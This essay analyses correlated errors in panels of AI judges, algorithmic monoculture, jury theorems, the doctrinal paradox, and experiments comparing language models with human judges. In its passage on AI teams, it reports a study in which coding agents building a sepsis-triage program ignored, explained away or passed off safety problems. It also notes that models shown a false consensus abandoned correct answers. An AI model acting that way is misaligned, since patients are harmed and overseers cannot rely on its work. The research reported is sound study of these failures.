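*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a mean correlation of 0.391 among the errors of nine models. That gives the panel 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At the same correlation, the ceiling is 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 effective votes, however many models are added. The table shows how quickly panels approach their ceilings.

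| Voters | r = 0.1 | r = 0.391 | r = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

If each model is wrong on 32% of questions, roughly the average in Kohli's main test, a correlation of 0.391 means that when one model is wrong, another is also wrong 59% of the time.

The formula describes how much the average of the votes varies. It doesn't give the majority's accuracy, which also depends on how accurate the voters are and which of them are wrong together.

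### Nine models from seven companies

Kohli's panel had nine models, two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In two tests, MNLI and SNLI, the models read a pair of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. In another, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of events. Each of these three tests had 1,000 questions that 100 people had also answered, and the most common human answer to each question counted as correct. In a further test, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two chatbot responses, with the right choice fixed in advance.

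Kohli simulated independent voting to find out what it would achieve. The simulation drew each model's vote separately, using that model's record of mistakes on questions of similar difficulty.

| Test | Panel majority | Best single model | Majority if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
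| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On MNLI, the panel was 22 percentage points less accurate than independent voting would have been, and no more accurate than its best member. Kohli estimates that questions that are hard for everyone account for only about 7% of the 22-point shortfall, or 14% when questions are divided more finely by difficulty. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so a question that is easy for people and hard for every model still counts as correlated error.

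All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The models all gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if errors had been independent. An official who treats a 9–0 vote as near-certain would therefore accept a wrong answer about one time in eleven on this kind of question.

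Some of these errors are debatable, but ambiguity can't be the main explanation. Of the 51 questions that every model got wrong, 36 came from the third of the test on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the models' answer. Even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, though, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes, and the RewardBench questions, which have fixed answers, gave the lowest number of all.

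Kohli tried several remedies, but rewording the question, reversing the order of the answers and adding randomness to the models' output made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. Using models from different companies offered little protection either, since the most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

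People seem to do better. Kohli estimates that human annotators would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. But Kohli did not track individual annotators across questions. The estimate comes from drawing ten answers per question from the pool of 100, as if the annotators were interchangeable. The most common human answer also counts as correct, so a mistake that most people share is not counted, but the models' most common answer can still be marked wrong. This biases the comparison in people's favor. It is also weak evidence about a trained committee whose members have all read the same briefing books.

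### Newer and better models

Most of Kohli's nine models are out of date. GPT-4o, for example, came out in 2024. But the evidence so far suggests that better models make more mistakes in common.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one large set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed.

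Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They used 400 questions from a later version of RewardBench to compare leading commercial models with five small ones that anyone can download.

| Panel | Average member's accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
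| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| The same six plus the five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models from different companies erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Nobody has established why. Good models may have learned from much the same text, or they may get the easy questions right and err only on the same hard or badly labelled ones. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the small models' mistakes, the correlation between errors on these questions hardly changed.

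The table also shows why an office shouldn't choose a panel by its number of effective votes. The five small models had almost twice as many effective votes as the three leading ones but were far less accurate. Effective votes indicate how much the members add to one another, and three excellent models may still be the better choice even if they add little.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models, most of them newer than Kohli's, on the same three kinds of language test. The panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, no more than Kohli's panel, which was less than a third of the size. There are now newer models than these too, but two generations have given similar results.

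Li and colleagues also measured how well the panel reproduces human disagreement. If 60% of people give one answer, 30% another and 10% a third, a good stand-in for the public should split in roughly the same way. By this test, the 32 models did as well as about 2.3 randomly chosen people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. An office that consults many models to hear a range of opinion would therefore get a much narrower range than the number of models suggests. A third measure, of how varied the models' departures from the human answers were, gave the equivalent of 4.2 to 6.5 people, so a panel's value depends partly on what it is used for.

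### When a panel still helps

Several studies do find a benefit from adding models. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check labels for online shopping. The 21 judges amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge. This counts against the prediction that a panel with correlated errors will do little better than its best member. The correlation was 0.53 between judges based on the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding new instructions.

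Beale (2026), in *Quantifying how AI Panels improve precision*, estimates a larger gain on a task closer to public work. Five AI systems scored 200 company directors' CVs for a seat on the boards of large British companies. Beale used these scores and simulated ones to derive an approximate formula for the benefit of a larger panel. It predicts that a single system's top fifth of candidates will contain about 64% of the people who belong there, compared with 75% for a panel of three and 80% for a panel of five. The "true" ranking in this study is a weighted mixture of the five systems' own scores, so the study couldn't detect an error that all five shared, such as undervaluing the same sort of candidate. Beale warns that the formula therefore gives an upper bound on the gain.

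In contrast to these results, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that juries using the median of several models' scores were not reliably more accurate than the best single judge on any of seven sets of cases.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the panel is compared with. Kohli's models averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the panel's 72.0% was clearly better than picking a model at random, but no better than picking the best one. An office needs a few hundred past cases with reliable answers to know which model is best, and for many public decisions it has none. In those cases, a panel is a sensible way to reduce the risk of relying on a bad model.

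If the office has such cases, it can also use them to choose the panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. In every test, they found a swap that made the panel 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and 25% to 56% more varied by their third measure. The added models ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy and replaced strong models that duplicated one another. Because the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same questions, the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

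Hossain and colleagues similarly found that adding the five small models to the six leading ones raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, although the small models were much less accurate. On a second set of questions, about the safety of chatbot responses, the mixed panel reached 71.3%, more than any other panel they tried.

Including something other than a model's opinion can also make a panel more varied. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven models judging proposed solutions with a separate verification signal. The panel became more accurate, but its effective number of votes didn't detectably change. The formula for that number averages over all votes, whereas the whole gain came from close ones, where one ballot can change the result. By contrast, Hossain and colleagues constructed a test set in which a subgroup of judges produced wrong majorities, and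 the formula's estimate rose from 3.4 to 6.0 votes even as majority decisions became less reliable.

### Evidence that everyone shares

Even if engineers could build nine models with nothing in common, all nine would still read the same file. If the applicant's employer has sent the office a false pay record, it will probably mislead all nine models, as it would nine people.

In the earlier example of a committee for which one case in five is misleading, those cases alone give the members' errors a correlation of 0.19. Nine such voters have 3.6 effective votes, and adding more voters cannot raise that above 5.3.

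The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann turned this idea into a jury theorem of their own, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. They assume that votes are independent given all the circumstances that the voters share, such as the evidence. They don't assume that voters are always better than a coin flip. It is enough that competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. A larger group is then still more reliable than a smaller one, but its accuracy rises towards a limit:

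limit = probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth + ½ × probability that they favour neither side

If the file points the right way in 85% of cases, the wrong way in 10%, and neither way in 5%, even an unlimited number of voters will be right only 87.5% of the time. Better models can raise this limit if they correctly interpret files that would mislead a weaker reader. Raising it further requires different evidence. The limit doesn't apply in the same way to voters who each gather their own information, like doctors who run separate tests. A committee member who telephones the employer may therefore be worth more than several additional readers of the file, whether people or models. An office could also enable its AI system to make such enquiries.

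### One model in many offices

Correlated errors matter across offices as well as within a panel. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on the same model, or on models that make the same mistakes.

Suppose a benefits office refuses 10% of valid claims, and refused applicants can ask a second office to look again. If the second office has the same error rate but errs independently, 1% of valid claims are refused twice. If both offices use one model that always gives the same answer to the same file, 10% are refused twice, and the review corrects none of the errors. If they use two different models whose errors have a correlation of 0.56, 6% are refused twice. Each office's own accuracy statistics would look the same in all three cases.

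Kim and colleagues tested something similar with real CVs and job descriptions. In their simulation, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that a language model ranked highest. If 20 firms had each ranked the applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random from a varied set, about 20% received none. If all the firms used the same model, the share would be 75%, since every firm would interview the same people.

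Rejection by every firm can be fair, since competent firms ought to agree about an applicant who can't do the job, whereas random ranking ignores ability. Kim and colleagues also mention an argument that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who receive offers have more of them to choose from. This argument is weaker for public offices, since a person who needs one particular benefit gains nothing from other people having more choice.

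Monoculture's one practical advantage is that an error repeated in every office is easier to notice and can be corrected everywhere at once. But someone has to look for the error, and before it is corrected it will have affected far more people than one bad panel could.

### Why larger panels look more divided

An office that uses several models must also decide whether to publish their votes. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a panel of independent advisers becomes more reliable as it grows, but also looks more divided.

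They count a panel as visibly divided if at least two advisers vote on each side. Suppose there are K independent advisers, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. We subtract from 1 the probabilities that the vote is unanimous or has a single dissenter:

P(visible dissent) = 1 − p^K − K × p^(K−1) × q − q^K − K × q^(K−1) × p

If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but at least two advisers dissent in 61% of cases. Anyone who distrusts such split votes would distrust most of the panel's decisions, even though almost all of them are right.

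With less accurate advisers, a split becomes more likely than a correct majority once the panel is large enough. (Both can happen at once, since the majority of a split panel may well be right.) The threshold is 6 advisers if each is right 60% of the time, 14 at 70%, and 32 at 75%. At 80% or above, a split is never more likely than a correct majority, however large the panel.

The boundary is where two probabilities shrink at the same rate as the panel grows. In a large panel, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq) and the chance of a near-unanimous vote by roughly p. These factors are equal when p² = 4pq, or p = 4q, so p = 0.8. Below that, near-unanimous votes become rare faster than wrong majorities do.

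People should still pay attention to a split vote. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 vote. A losing applicant who sees 8–6 has some reason for doubt, though less than they may infer from the count alone. Sasahara and colleagues propose that designers test whether people judge better when they see the individual votes, the margin with an estimate of confidence, or one combined answer with the full vote available on request. Their paper contains no experiments with people.

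Real panels of models are likely to look less divided than this because their errors are correlated. If Kohli's nine models had each been right 67.5% of the time on every question, independently of the others, they would have agreed unanimously on about 3% of the MNLI questions, but they agreed unanimously on 32%. Easy questions explain part of the difference, but Sasahara and colleagues suggest treating the part that such factors don't explain as evidence that the models aren't independent. An office that runs a panel of models ought to be concerned if they almost never disagree.

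### Models that discuss before they vote

Language models can also read one another's answers and revise their own, a method called multi-agent debate. An early study by Yilun Du and colleagues found that copies of a model did better at arithmetic and factual questions after such an exchange than one copy working alone. But a debate usually ends in a vote, so the improvement may come from the vote. *Debate or Vote* (2025), by Hyeong Kyu Choi and two colleagues, separated the effects of debate and voting and found that majority voting alone produced most of the gain.

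The theory gives a reason to expect this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who already know similar things and reason in similar ways gain little from deliberating. Copies of one model given the same file are an extreme case because, unlike the surgeon on an FDA panel, they have no private experience to share. Discussion can also do harm, as it does among people. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which models shown a simulated consensus of their peers gave wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly alone. The models made fewer of these errors when one peer argued for the correct answer.

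Groups of models may also divide up a job instead of voting on it, which creates a different problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams in which one agent acted as project manager and eight wrote code. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500.

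The agents couldn't meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients. Even with no unnecessary treatment, this would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept in order to save money, a value judgment of the kind public committees make.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams of agents than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task. All the agents in a team ran on the same model and had the same goals, so the only difference was how they divided the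 work.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. When they found a problem outside their own part, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's business. But developers train agents to keep to their instructions, and an agent that interferes with everything can also be dangerous, so this behaviour is not entirely a defect.

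Several obvious remedies didn't work reliably: giving the agents a group chat, having them review one another's code, and telling the reviewers to look specifically for safety problems. A combination of two measures worked for all the models. The manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and it made one agent responsible for meeting them, with the power to change anyone's code. A public office could copy this arrangement, but it would still need a person who is accountable for the results, because an agent in charge of safety faces no consequences when the program sends home a patient with sepsis.

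## Appeal courts and AI judges: consistency across issues and cases

Legal decisions usually depend on several connected questions, and a bench of judges can give contradictory answers to them even when each judge's own answers are consistent. This can't happen when a committee votes on a single yes-or-no question, although the committee can still be wrong.

Consider a tribunal of three that must award a disability benefit if the applicant's condition is severe and prevents work, and must otherwise refuse it. The members read the file and reach these views:

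| Member | Is the condition severe? | Does it prevent work? | Award the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the members vote on the conclusion, the applicant loses two to one. If they vote on the two premises and then apply the law to the results, she wins. Nobody has changed their mind or made a logical error, so the choice of procedure decides the case.

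Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager analysed this problem in a 1986 article on how courts decide, and Kornhauser later named it the doctrinal paradox. Its general form is called the discursive dilemma. Either result is awkward for the tribunal. If it refuses the benefit, it cannot name a condition that the applicant failed to meet, because a majority found that she met both. If it awards the benefit, it does so although two of its three members think the law forbids it.

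Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, worked out which procedure makes fewer mistakes. They assume that each member has the same probability, above one half, of being right on each premise, and that all these judgments are independent. If that probability is 70%, a majority of three is right about any one premise 78.4% of the time, so it accepts two true premises 61.5% of the time (0.784 × 0.784). In a vote on the conclusion, each member supports a valid claim only if she gets both premises right, which happens 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7).

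| The applicant in fact meets | Award after voting on premises | Award after voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| One condition | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Neither condition | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Voting on premises produces more awards, both deserved and undeserved, than voting on the conclusion. Alabert and Farré prove that it is the better procedure for a panel of any size if wrongful refusals and wrongful awards count equally. If one mistake counts for more, voting on the conclusion may be better. But enlarging the panel can make voting on the conclusion worse. Each member is usually right about each premise but supports a valid claim only 49% of the time, so a very large panel would refuse nearly all valid claims.

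### Why a cleverer rule doesn't help

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, for connected propositions like the tribunal's, no voting rule can meet four conditions at once. The rule must accept any combination of consistent individual opinions. It must treat all members alike. It must settle each proposition only by the members' opinions on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. And it must always return a complete and consistent set of answers. Replacing majority voting with another rule can therefore avoid the contradiction only by giving up at least one of these conditions.

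The proof can be shown with a tribunal of three members. Two members accept that the condition is severe, two accept that it prevents work, and two accept that the tribunal should refuse the benefit. Under a rule that treats all members alike and all propositions alike, the tribunal must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it refuses a benefit that it has found to be due. If it rejects them, it awards the benefit to someone who, by its own findings, meets neither condition.

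*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) extends this kind of result from yes-or-no questions to numbers. In its example, three experts forecast a country's productivity (GDP per worker), its number of workers and its GDP, and all agree that GDP is the product of the other two.

| | Productivity (euros) | Workers (millions) | GDP (billion euros) | Productivity × workers (billion euros) |
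|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 | 3,393 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 | 2,756 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 | 2,900 | 2,756 |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 | 3,016 | 3,090 |

Each expert's figures are consistent, but neither the medians nor the averages are. Dietrich and List then list six conditions that a good rule might meet:

- **Universality:** the rule accepts every combination of individually consistent estimates.
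- **Collective rationality:** the group's estimates are consistent with one another.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which view.
- **Pairwise neutrality:** when the group is split between two complete sets of estimates, the rule doesn't favour one for its content. If certain members would win with set A against set B, the same members would win with B against A.
- **Issuewise independence:** the group's estimate of GDP depends only on the members' estimates of GDP, and likewise for every other variable.
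- **Reinforcement monotonicity:** if a member adopts the group's result as her own view, the result stays the same.

Their Theorem 1 states that no rule meets all six if the problem connects three or more questions whose answers can be inconsistent together even though every smaller part of the set is consistent. The tribunal's questions and the three economic variables are both connected in this way. The theorem is related to Arrow's theorem on rankings.

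The conditions clash partly because they prevent one expert from beating two who agree. Suppose one expert who backs set A could beat two who back set B. By reinforcement monotonicity, A would still win if one of the two switched to A. But by anonymity and neutrality, a single backer would win with either set, so B, which now has only one backer, would also have to win, which is impossible. The conditions therefore lead towards something like a majority vote or a median. Issuewise independence then makes the group apply that rule to each question separately, and nothing ensures that the separate answers are consistent.

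Familiar rules escape the theorem by breaking at least one condition:

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Median on each question | Collective rationality |
| Average on each question | Collective rationality and reinforcement monotonicity |
| The most common complete set of answers | Issuewise independence |
| Always the answers of one fixed member (dictatorship) | Anonymity |

### Strategic voting

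Issuewise independence protects the group against strategic voting, in which members misreport their views to get the result they want. Apart from this benefit, it looks like the easiest condition to give up, because it seems odd to estimate GDP without considering what the experts think about productivity and employment.

Suppose the experts use the average. Expert 1 believes that productivity will be 116,000 euros, while the panel's average is 103,000. If she reports 155,000 instead, the average rises to 116,000. Under the median rule, the same lie would leave the result unchanged at 106,000.

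Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if a member can ever move the group's answer to a question towards her own sincere answer by misreporting her views. Their Theorem 2 shows that any rule that accepts all consistent opinions and can't be manipulated must satisfy issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity. Theorem 3, which follows from the other two, shows that for connected questions, no rule that satisfies universality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality can be both collectively rational and immune to manipulation. A group that wants to keep the first three conditions must therefore risk either contradicting itself or rewarding dishonest votes.

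The tribunal faces this choice too. If it votes on the premises, Ben expects it to award a benefit that he thinks is unlawful. He can prevent this by voting that the condition isn't severe, although he believes it is. Only Ana then accepts severity, so the tribunal refuses the benefit. Its decision is now consistent, but its official reason is a finding that two of the three members privately reject. Voting on the conclusion would remove Ben's reason to lie, but it would leave the tribunal without an agreed explanation.

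Dietrich and List point out that whether members act on such an opportunity depends on what they know about one another's views and whether they care about honesty as well as the result. Appeal judges often know a lot about their colleagues' views because they sit together repeatedly and discuss drafts. They also sign their opinions, which gives them more reason to be sincere.

### Two ways out

Dietrich and List show that the median is always consistent if, for any two members, one gives answers at least as high as the other's on every question. If Cora had answered no to both questions, for example, Ben would have been in the middle on everything, and the majority would have matched his consistent answers. But a committee can't count on its members' answers to fit this pattern. The economists' estimates don't, because Expert 2 has the lowest figure for productivity and the highest for employment.

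The other solution is the premise-based rule. The group chooses some questions as premises, takes the median answer to each, and derives the rest. The economists would settle on productivity of 106,000 euros and 26 million workers, and multiply them to get a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. The result is always consistent. Nobody can move the group's answer on a premise closer to their own view by misreporting that view, but Ben's example shows that members can still manipulate the conclusion.

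The result also depends on which questions count as premises. If the economists had started with GDP and employment, they would have derived productivity of about 111,500 euros from the same opinions. The choice is easier for the tribunal because the law distinguishes the conditions from the award. Dietrich and List warn that there may be no clear way to tell premises from conclusions in a complex system such as an economy or the climate.

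### One judge in place of several

If one AI system replaces the tribunal, the dilemma disappears. The system awards the benefit if it finds both conditions met and refuses it otherwise. It escapes the theorem as a dictatorial rule does, because the result no longer depends on several people's judgments. There are also no tribunal members to vote strategically, although applicants may still adapt what they submit.

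A single human judge also avoids these contradictions, so the benefit isn't specific to AI. Legal systems use single judges for many trials and benches for many appeals, where they accept some risk of contradiction so that several judges read a hard case. Replacing an appeal bench with one program loses those separate readings.

Many people's judgments influence the program's answer, because developers train language models on enormous numbers of legal opinions, textbooks and arguments. But an aggregation rule combines judgments about the case in hand, and none of those people has read this applicant's file, so the program still judges the case alone. Training also doesn't count people equally, since a prolific writer contributes more text than someone who never published, and the developer decides what to include and which answers to reward. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary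 Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) argues that private interests inherently shape these models and make them unreliable arbiters of language. If we did treat training as an aggregation rule, Theorem 1 would apply to it as well, and anonymity would be among the first conditions to fail.

The choice of a single AI judge can greatly affect the outcome. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* examined 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity arises and the other party can be fully compensated. When the person asking wasn't a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Either system might look consistent on its own, but a public body that chose between them would be settling a disputed legal question for everyone, perhaps without knowing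 it.

### A war crimes appeal

AI hasn't yet replaced an appeal court. In an April 2026 lecture, the legal scholar Eric Posner said surveys suggest that most US federal judges use AI tools in some way (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). He also said that AI may first decide disputes in private arbitration, for which the American Arbitration Association has developed a platform. Researchers have therefore compared AI with judges by giving models cases that human judges had already decided in experiments.

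One of these cases comes from *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016), in which US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that did not require this proof, which supported the conviction, and others received one that did, which supported reversing it. The defendant was either a man who deeply regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or one who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. His later attitude was meant to be legally irrelevant.

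Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same four versions of the case, 25 times each. They compared its decisions with those of 31 judges and of 91 students from a follow-up experiment. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
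| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The judges were influenced by sympathy and showed no reliable tendency to follow the precedent. GPT-4o and the students reliably tended to follow the precedent and were not influenced by sympathy. Legal scholars call this approach formalism, meaning that the decision follows from legal materials alone. The judges behaved more as legal realists expect, with morality, policy or personal reactions also affecting the result.

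The contrast is less sharp than the labels suggest. Most of the difference between GPT-4o and the judges is in the first row, and each of the judges' percentages is based on about eight people, since the 31 judges were split across four versions. GPT-4o also upheld 76% of convictions when the precedent favoured reversing them. Posner and Saran suspect that it tends to affirm whatever the lower court decided. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so departing from it wasn't necessarily a mistake.

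GPT-4o and the judges also worked under different conditions. The trial judgments averaged about 164,000 words, more than GPT-4o could process, so it worked from summaries it had written. The judges had the full documents but less than an hour to use them. Three judges gave reasons that supported the opposite of their decision. Posner and Saran never found this in GPT-4o's answers. This is direct but limited evidence about consistency, and the judges' time limit may explain their errors.

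Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy and it should too, it still treated both defendants alike, but it stopped following the precedent. When they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in all four versions.

### A car accident in two states

Few judges ever decide a war crimes case, so Posner and Saran's next experiment used a more ordinary case from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022). In that earlier study, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. The injured passenger had suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm. In the materials the judges received, Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap.

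Some judges had to apply Wyoming's rule, which uses the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to apply South Dakota's more flexible standard, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to be the state where both people lived at the time. They also varied where the accident happened and which party deserved more sympathy, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer. Combining the two rules with these variations made eight versions.

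In *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026), GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. The judges gave it 52% of the time, or 61% if each version counts equally. With that equal weighting, they gave it 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and 45% under South Dakota's standard. Klerman and Spamann themselves saw at best weak evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do, and no evidence that sympathy mattered.

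Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, so it would be unfair to conclude that judges do little better than chance. The standard lists several considerations, including where the injury occurred and where the parties' relationship was centred. One judge who applied Kansas law explained that the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas, which is a recognisable legal argument. However, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) notes that judges who should have used the flexible standard tended to decide according to the place of the accident. Some may have been applying the older rule out of habit.

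The judges also seem to have disliked the cap. As the experimenters understood the law, it required 46% of the judges to apply the cap, but only 31% did. They avoided the cap more often under the flexible standard, which gives a judge more room to justify avoiding it.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's score of 100%. Four other models scored between 75% and 92%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%. Two of Meta's Llama models avoided the cap much as the judges had.

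### Rewordings and repeated runs

GPT-5's perfect record supports the prediction that one decider is more consistent than a majority. Posner and Saran also changed the instructions, telling the model that it was in an experiment and asking it directly to consider sympathy. It still gave the expected answer every time. But the case has a clear answer once one accepts the researchers' reading of the law. Inconsistent answers would be more likely in close cases, which appeal courts see more often than most courts do.

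Other tests have also found inconsistency. Posner and Saran cite Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which of two parties should win various legal disputes. Even with the randomness setting at zero, some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions when asked them again in identical words. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models' interpretations of legal texts were unstable and didn't match people's judgments. Related work by Brandon Waldon, who co-wrote that paper, and others found that slight changes of wording often produced markedly different answers. These results show that using a single program doesn't guarantee consistency, though they concern models older than GPT-5 and don't show that newer ones fail in the same way.

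Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments tests consistency across connected questions in the way the tribunal's case requires. An office could test this by asking a model, in separate runs, whether a condition is severe, whether it prevents work, and whether the applicant should get the benefit. On a borderline file, the model might accept each of the two premises in 70% of runs, independently. It would then award the benefit in the 49% of runs where it accepts both, and its answers within each run would be consistent. But if the office took the three answers from three different runs, they would contradict one another about half the time.

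Engineers often deal with unstable answers by running a model several times and taking the majority answer, but this brings back the discursive dilemma. Three runs that answer yes-yes, yes-no and no-yes produce the same contradictory majorities as Ana, Ben and Cora, and a panel of different models can do the same. An office can use several runs and still avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and deriving the award from them, or by adopting one run's answers as a whole.

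### Consistent mistakes

GPT-4.1 scored 50% in the accident case, close to the judges' 52%, but its errors followed a very different pattern. It gave the expected answer every time under South Dakota's standard and never under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran suggest that it favoured the law of the parties' home state, whichever law governed.

A few test cases from Wyoming would reveal this error, whereas the judges' scattered errors show up only when many judges decide the same case. But an office may look only at stability and miss the error. *A Noise Audit of LLM Reasoning in Legal Decisions* (Ng, Reese and Zeneli), a small hackathon study, tested two models on predicting the outcomes of past cases. Their predictions varied little or not at all between runs but were only about as accurate as chance.

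A program can also apply the wrong law consistently if it is given outdated materials. Kansas's supreme court struck down the state's damages cap in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann had run their experiment. When Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the original materials and asked whether Kansas had a cap, it repeatedly answered yes, which was correct for the experiment. But in a real court, an outdated briefing could lead a program to apply repealed or invalid law to everyone until a person noticed. On a human bench, one well-informed judge might correct the others.

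### Law and fairness

Even when a program applies the right law, people disagree about whether it should always do so. Lawyers use "equity" to mean fairness in a particular case where a general rule would be harsh. The judges who avoided the Kansas cap may have been seeking equity, since the cap would have denied a badly injured woman two thirds of her damages.

There are good reasons to prefer GPT-5's approach. People rely on known rules when they buy insurance and plan their affairs. Legislatures cap damages for reasons such as the fear that juries award too much when harm is hard to value, and a judge who quietly avoids the cap overrides the legislature's decision. It would be worse still if a defendant's liability depended on whether he was a paramedic or a drug dealer.

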